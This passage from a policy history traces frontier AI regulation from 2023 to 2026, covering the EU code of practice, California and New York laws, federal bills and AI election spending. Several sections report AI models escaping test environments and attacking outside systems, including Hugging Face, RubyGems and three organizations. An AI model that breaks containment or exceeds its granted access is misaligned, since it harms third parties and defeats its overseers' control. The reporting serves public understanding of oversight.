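The code includes every minimum requirement that *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed for developers, from tests for dangerous abilities to reassessment when new information appears. Toby Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests at regular intervals during training. The code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the company sets by time, computing power or stage of development.

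The code follows the proposals less closely on near misses. Luke Muehlhauser wanted a regulator to collect reports of them. Under the code, a company has to consider near misses when it identifies risks and reviews its framework, but the reporting deadlines cover only serious incidents. The code also has no licensing requirement, so a company that has sent in its report can release the model without waiting for an answer.

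Anderljung helped write both the 2023 paper and the code, which is as direct a route from a funded proposal to an official text as any in this history. His influence is harder to judge, because leading companies had already published their own safety policies by 2024, with risk tiers and tests, and the chairs could have copied those. But some of the thinking behind these policies came from ARC Evals, the funded group that had tested GPT-4. The group, now called METR, has published a template for the framework that draws mainly on the code's third draft and secondarily on the companies' policies.

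### The fight over the list of risks

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft, it was on a second list with other harms to fundamental rights, and companies could choose whether to consider those risks. The compulsory list had shrunk to the four risks that are in the final code.

Brando Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They argued that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that Parliament and governments had agreed on. Civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, made a similar complaint. The complaint had good support in the Act, because its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and its preamble gives bias as an example. Companies are also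 unlikely to spend money looking for problems they are allowed to ignore.

Defenders of the shorter list could cite the same definition, which limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models. Only a very capable model is likely to help someone design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. But even a small, old model can rank job applicants unfairly, and the Act already has separate rules for hiring software.

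That is a fair reading of the law, but it doesn't account for how widely companies use these models. If hundreds of employers build hiring tools on one biased model, they could all reject the same applicants. The Future of Life Institute made the same argument in 2022.

The final wording is a compromise. Companies must now look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. A company can still conclude that the risk of discrimination from its model, for example, isn't systemic, but it must treat weapons and loss of control as systemic risks and analyse them in every case.

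The code's four compulsory risks are close to what longtermist donors worry about most, and some of the people who drafted the code shared those worries. But the companies' promises to the White House and the G7 code had already singled out weapons, hacking and self-replication, so the drafters did not need donors to suggest those risks.

### Who signed

By August 2025 the Commission had published a list of signatories, as IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed the rules in 2023, had also signed.

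Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company loses the benefits of any chapter it opts out of, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list of signatories.

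The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code. Refusing may even mean more work for the company, since it has to design its own proof of compliance and persuade the AI Office to accept it.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is too vague for a company to apply with confidence. Under guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. GPT-3 would qualify, since its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. A model that only transcribes speech would be too narrow to qualify, however much computing power went into it.

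Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 to adapt it without becoming a provider. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, that would cost around $9 million.

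This rule protects small businesses, and the burden on them had been a main argument in 2022. But someone can use a tiny fraction of that computing power to strip the safeguards from an open model, and the rule would not count them as a provider.

### Dozens of models above 10^25

Few models had passed the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations when negotiators agreed on it in 2023. Epoch AI counted more than 30 by June 2025, and the forecast mentioned earlier puts the total at 165 by the end of 2028.

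Those who want to raise the threshold say it was meant for the most advanced models and now catches many that are well behind them. The Act presumes that any model above the threshold matches the most advanced ones, which becomes less true every year. The argument against raising it is that a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. If a 2024 model could help with a cyberattack, a 2028 model that matches it probably can too, unless defences have improved.

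The number of models also overstates the burden on companies. A company can use one framework for everything it builds, reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and ask the Commission to exempt a weak model. Regulators get less relief because they have to read the reports. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the forecast is right and the unit does not grow, it will have between four and five models per staff member by the end of 2028.

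### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to delay the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

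The EU had begun the Act with rules for uses of AI, but by August 2026 the rules for models were in force and most of those for uses were not. This weakened the case for leaving discrimination off the code's compulsory list, because the separate rules for hiring software, which were supposed to deal with it, would not apply until more than a year later.

### The first months of enforcement

Companies have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

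The powers took effect around the time two AI companies reported attacks by their own models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

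On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI was one of the code's best-known signatories, and the reporting rule had already applied for nine months.

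In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

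*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was studying the companies' replies. By early December it had not announced a fine or recall under these rules.

Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the law is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Commission, however, says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

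The code supports the Commission's reading, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks during development as well as after release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Act would be weakest against the danger Shevlane and colleagues warned of in 2023, when they wanted companies to test models used only internally.

Funded groups are now pressing the EU to use its powers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the August requests a necessary but insufficient first step. In November, The Future Society and two other organizations asked EU leaders to go as far as fines and removal from the market if necessary. In their open letter, summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they point out that the strictest duties still depend on what companies report about themselves. They want the EU to be able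 to check claims about computing power and test results.

People from the same circles also hold official posts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. He was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. Critics of the code's priorities hold posts too. In November the Act's advisory forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs.

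## State laws and bills in Congress, 2024 to 2026

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule in January 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed nothing to replace it. State legislatures wrote their own rules, beginning with California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three outside groups as official sponsors. In California, sponsors formally back a bill and often help write it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a former Open Philanthropy grantee. Another was Encode, which began as a youth campaign against biased algorithms and lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, according to Justin Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (Stanford Review, 2026).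 The third, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on economic policy.

The funded groups had an official role in the California bill, whereas most of the evidence of influence in Washington and London came from similar wording or personal connections.

SB 1047 covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

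Before training such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass deaths from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm by a model acting with little human oversight. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

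SB 1047 would have let each developer assess its own model and release it without a licence or other approval. But the attorney general could have sued a developer that assessed its model badly. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 percent for a repeated violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

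Some of SB 1047's text came from Biden's order, including the speed and networking figures that defined a large computing cluster. Biden had asked owners to report such clusters, while the bill would have made them check the identity of customers who could train a covered model. The Future of Life Institute had suggested such checks in 2023.

### The campaign against SB 1047 and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator rallied start-ups against it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought the bill would discourage companies from sharing models, because a developer might be liable for what others did with a downloaded copy. Eight House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Critics pointed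 out that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had a stake in a company that sold AI safety services. He gave up the stake in July.

In August Wiener made several concessions, some at Anthropic's request. He dropped plans for a new state agency and removed a perjury clause that opponents had said could send developers to prison. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported the bill.

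Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to a large system even when it did something trivial.

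Newsom's first objection resembles Sara Hooker's case against compute thresholds, but it was probably not decisive. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, whose main duties applied to even fewer companies. The two bills differ much more in the duties they impose on developers and the consequences of failing to meet them.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that companies disclose more and that outsiders be able to check the disclosures. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around disclosure. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a new group whose co-founder Thomas Woodside had worked at the Center for AI Safety, replaced the center's lobbying arm as a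 sponsor. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, with support from Encode and others. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still resembled SB 1047. It barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign in December only after the sponsors accepted amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties by 90 percent and aligned most of the text with California's law.

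| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
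| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 lets a company decide which risks are acceptable but makes it an offence to break its published plan. The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees from retaliation if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. These protections matter because regulators cannot easily tell from a published plan whether the company follows it.

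The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and it would matter little to a leading laboratory. Companies may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits.

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two laws as the beginnings of a de facto national standard. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in spring 2026. How much the standard requires in practice will depend on California officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that their choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

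### Attempts to override the states

OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, that the federal government should set the rules, became part of a wider campaign in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz tried to keep a version of the provision in the Senate bill by tying it to federal broadband money, but senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

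Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation had campaigned against the ban, as had attorneys general from 40 states, Republican governors and child safety groups. The governors and child safety groups probably had more effect on Republican senators. Marsha Blackburn, who led the vote to remove the ban, represents Tennessee, which protects musicians' voices from AI imitation.

Republican leaders then tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. The bill's AI provisions mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* concern how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Hochul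 signed the RAISE Act later that month.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years and, in return, created federal duties for frontier developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes objections from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call, in a story that ArcaMax reprinted, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

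Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its override of state laws made it worse than nothing. That is a strong claim, since the draft's duties resembled California's, but it makes sense if the override was broad enough to remove state laws on other subjects, such as child safety, for which the draft offered no replacement.

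The sponsors narrowed the override of state AI laws in July, and a Senate draft revived it in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators wanted the override, a duty of care for AI companies, and federal power to stop a release. Two days later, a coalition asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, so resistance to the override extended well beyond groups with longtermist funding.

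By December, none of the three main frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's models, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test that the models escaped, and the agent had reached several outside systems.

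Three bills appeared within two days of OpenAI's announcement:

- *21 July.* Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before release.
- *23 July.* Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.
- *23 July.* Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter and revised version of their June draft.

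The break-in cannot be the reason for all three. Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI came forward, and most of the FRONTIER Act had been public for seven weeks. Lieu, however, had found a specific threat missing in 2024, and the break-in supplied one. He cited it directly, saying that the danger was "no longer theoretical".

Justin Wang sees a premeditated effort by effective altruists to use the incident to win public support for a slowdown. He points out that about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter on 28 July asking the government to slow the automation of AI research, and that Encode helped organize it. Encode's help is good evidence that advocates were ready to use the opportunity, but it is not evidence that they wrote Lieu's bill. Wang bases that claim mostly on timing, political donations and people's previous jobs. Any campaign would try to use an event that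 seemed to prove it right, and the companies themselves had disclosed the facts.

The incidents had a clearer effect on what lawmakers later asked for. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November Sara Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by saying that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments".

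### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act starts from the familiar 10^26 operations and then sorts developers by money. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which keeps the duties of the one below:

- *Any developer of a frontier model* publishes a report on each new model and tells the government about critical safety incidents.
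- *A large developer*, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, publishes a safety plan, follows it, and undergoes an independent audit every year.
- *A very large developer*, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, also hires an "independent verification organization" to assess its safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records.

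This is the kind of mixed trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed in 2025. The compute threshold determines whether a developer is covered, and the developer's spending determines how extensive its duties are. A frugal company that trained a dangerous model for $200 million would face only the lightest duties.

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. The bill would not require licences for the models themselves. A verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

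Under the bill, a verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe.

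Four members from both parties cosponsored the bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One of them, Scott Peters, had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

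By December, Trahan had revised the bill again and removed its override of stronger state laws. The bill still set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking.

### Approval, resident inspectors and off switches

On 3 December Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee it, and independent organizations would do the testing. Blumenthal and Hawley outlined the same basic plan in 2023, but they wanted an independent body to run it.

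Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy prefer government inspectors. They published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

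The draft would also let CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, require a company to set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a required amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The center would need far more money and staff to do any of this. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

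The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Muehlhauser proposed something similar in 2023. Such an order would work on a model running on the company's own computers but would do little about a copy that someone had already stolen or downloaded.

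Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI kill switch bill in the Senate in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these proposals had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Measure | Which of the five tools | Trigger | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
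|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Compute threshold, testing, incident reporting | 10^26 operations and $100 million | A court, if the attorney general sued | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Compute threshold, incident reporting, testing as the company's own plan describes | 10^26 operations; revenue for the main duties | Nobody | In force |
| RAISE Act | Compute threshold, incident reporting, testing as the company's own plan describes | 10^26 operations; revenue for the main duties | Nobody | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
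| FRONTIER Act | Compute threshold, incident reporting, outside assessment of the largest developers | 10^26 operations; revenue and spending for heavier duties | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Revised, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Licensing, testing by independent organizations | Release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing by government evaluators, incident reporting, a stronger safety institute | Internal or public use of a frontier model | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
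| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July, not passed |

Pending bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who lead most of these efforts, will then control Congress, but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

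### Who helped write the federal bills

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act revised their June draft over seven weeks of feedback from outside groups and narrowed its override of state laws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The supporters they listed include Fathom, a group that campaigns for a market of independent verifiers. The bill's main new requirement for the largest developers is to hire such a verifier. Fathom praised the finished bill, but that does not prove it wrote the requirement.

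SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. One way this could happen is that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. The FRONTIER Act has the same numbers and the same four crimes in the same order, so the federal drafters evidently worked from California's law. Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored that law, so the funded groups had some influence on the federal definition even if they never spoke to Trahan or Obernolte.

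Beyer said the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft meets all three main demands of the September coalition letter: safety standards set by the government, mandatory outside evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. However, the letter was sent to the Senate, and the demands were common by then.

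In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Many AI safety advocates also criticized the bill. Anthropic and the safety groups wanted different laws on this question, although some critics of the funders treat them as a single interest.

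### Why licensing disappeared and came back

SB 1047 never included licensing, and SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's duty to take reasonable care. Wiener and Bores each needed a governor's signature, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. A requirement to publish a safety plan was easier to accept because the leading companies had already promised to publish one, so they could hardly call it unworkable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such plans, three years after OpenAI publicly asked for licences. A disclosure law also avoids having to set the standard a model must meet, a problem that troubled supporters of licensing in 2023.

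The laws that passed left out licensing, but people kept proposing it. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes further than RAND's or Muehlhauser's proposals. It would require a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 operations, another to run a data centre capable of more than 10^17 operations per second, and a third to build applications on a licensed model. The data centre threshold is equivalent to about 320 A100 chips, a third of the RAND plan's figure and a thousandth of Biden's. The regulator would also ban superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems.

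Bills in Congress focused more on testing. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, where all three of the main 2026 proposals would also put their regulator. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

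Approval before release became easier to propose in 2026, partly because models had broken into real companies and supporters could cite those incidents instead of hypothetical ones. The Trump administration's own actions also helped. Trump's June order stated that it authorized no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps his administration took after Anthropic announced Mythos in April together amount to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues likewise say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. If officials already decide informally which models may be released, a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal can look like a restraint on them.

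None of this shows that a licensing bill could pass. A senator risks little by introducing one in the last month of a Congress, while Wiener and Bores had to write bills that a governor would sign.

### From catastrophe to loss of control

Public arguments for these measures changed faster than the measures' definitions. In 2024 Wiener and his sponsors talked about catastrophic harm, such as a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid, which opponents called speculative. In 2025 Wiener put "transparency" in the title of SB 53 and argued that the public should be able to see what companies had promised. By autumn 2026 lawmakers were talking about models that escape.

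In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote of researchers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" and said he had been hearing for years about an existential threat to humankind. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential". Jacobs spoke of public safety, critical infrastructure and national security.

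California's earlier SB 1047 and SB 53 also addressed loss of control. SB 1047 covered models that do great harm with little human oversight, and SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe. But SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so SB 53 would not have required a report unless the incident involved that kind of deception. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring that anyone be hurt.

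## Election spending and political attacks on the funders, 2025 and 2026

Both the AI industry and its critics spent heavily to elect members of Congress who would take their side on the 2026 bills. The money came largely from AI companies, their investors and their staff, whereas Open Philanthropy's earlier grants in Washington had mostly paid for research and training. Officials who opposed regulation still aimed much of their criticism at effective altruists, while some people in the AI safety field thought effective altruism had become too friendly with the companies.

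### Wealth from Anthropic

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it began running funds that other donors could join. The richest potential donors are at Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. The company's pledged shares are worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, while Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion to all causes through Open Philanthropy by 2025.

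Much of the pledged money may go to global health or other causes rather than AI safety, donors could take decades to spend it, and the share price could fall. The best-known forecast, by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, covers every kind of charity. He projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

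The sums already committed to AI safety are much smaller. Stan reports a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. That grant equals almost a quarter of the combined value of Open Philanthropy's main AI policy grants in Washington from 2019 to 2024. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, estimates that effective altruist donors have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Her total includes gifts from Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried as well as from Moskovitz.

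### Researchers and advocates

Some people in the movement thought the funders had spent too much on research and too little on advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. His group lobbied Congress and was short of money, so he stood to benefit if funders agreed.

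The ratio depends on who counts as an advocate. Jeff Alstott was a researcher at RAND, but he also sent a licensing plan to people who could promote it. Open Philanthropy's grants still fit the complaint, since two-thirds of the Washington money went to CSET, a research center.

In the funders' defence, advocates need proposals worth promoting, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2023 that none of his twelve ideas was ready to enact. American tax law also penalizes private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying. Events since then offer some support for each side. RAND's researchers probably helped shape Biden's reporting rule, which lasted less than fifteen months. California's SB 53, which advocacy groups sponsored, is still in force.

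### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the election money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign. Leading the Future, the industry's largest network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, its main opponent, supports stronger safeguards. Both have separate arms for backing Democrats and Republicans.

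The table draws on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*.

| Network | Main donors | November results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost the three close races it chose; won safe seats and Florida's 25th district |
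| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's non-profit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Little of this money is longtermist philanthropy of the kind that paid for CSET or Horizon. American law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so an ordinary charitable grant could not pay for these advertisements. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also differ from longtermist funders in their concerns. Gage describes them as populists who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

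Individual donors are the clearest link between the election spending and effective altruism. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, names a researcher at Redwood and Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. Eliosoff gave to candidates of both parties. He had seen crypto companies spend heavily in 2024 and feared that a rich AI lobby would scare politicians into silence.

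Anthropic is harder to classify because it has a business to protect but also has old ties to the donors and shares some of their fears. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats it as part of the industry, and finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the election. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million by mid-October. Adding the two figures would probably count some of Anthropic's money twice.

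It is also unclear how many of Public First's advertisements Anthropic paid for. In May, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted that the company's first $20 million could fund public education but not election spending, and that the network had not disclosed who was funding its super PACs. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists another $30 million from undisclosed sources.

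### How much each side spent

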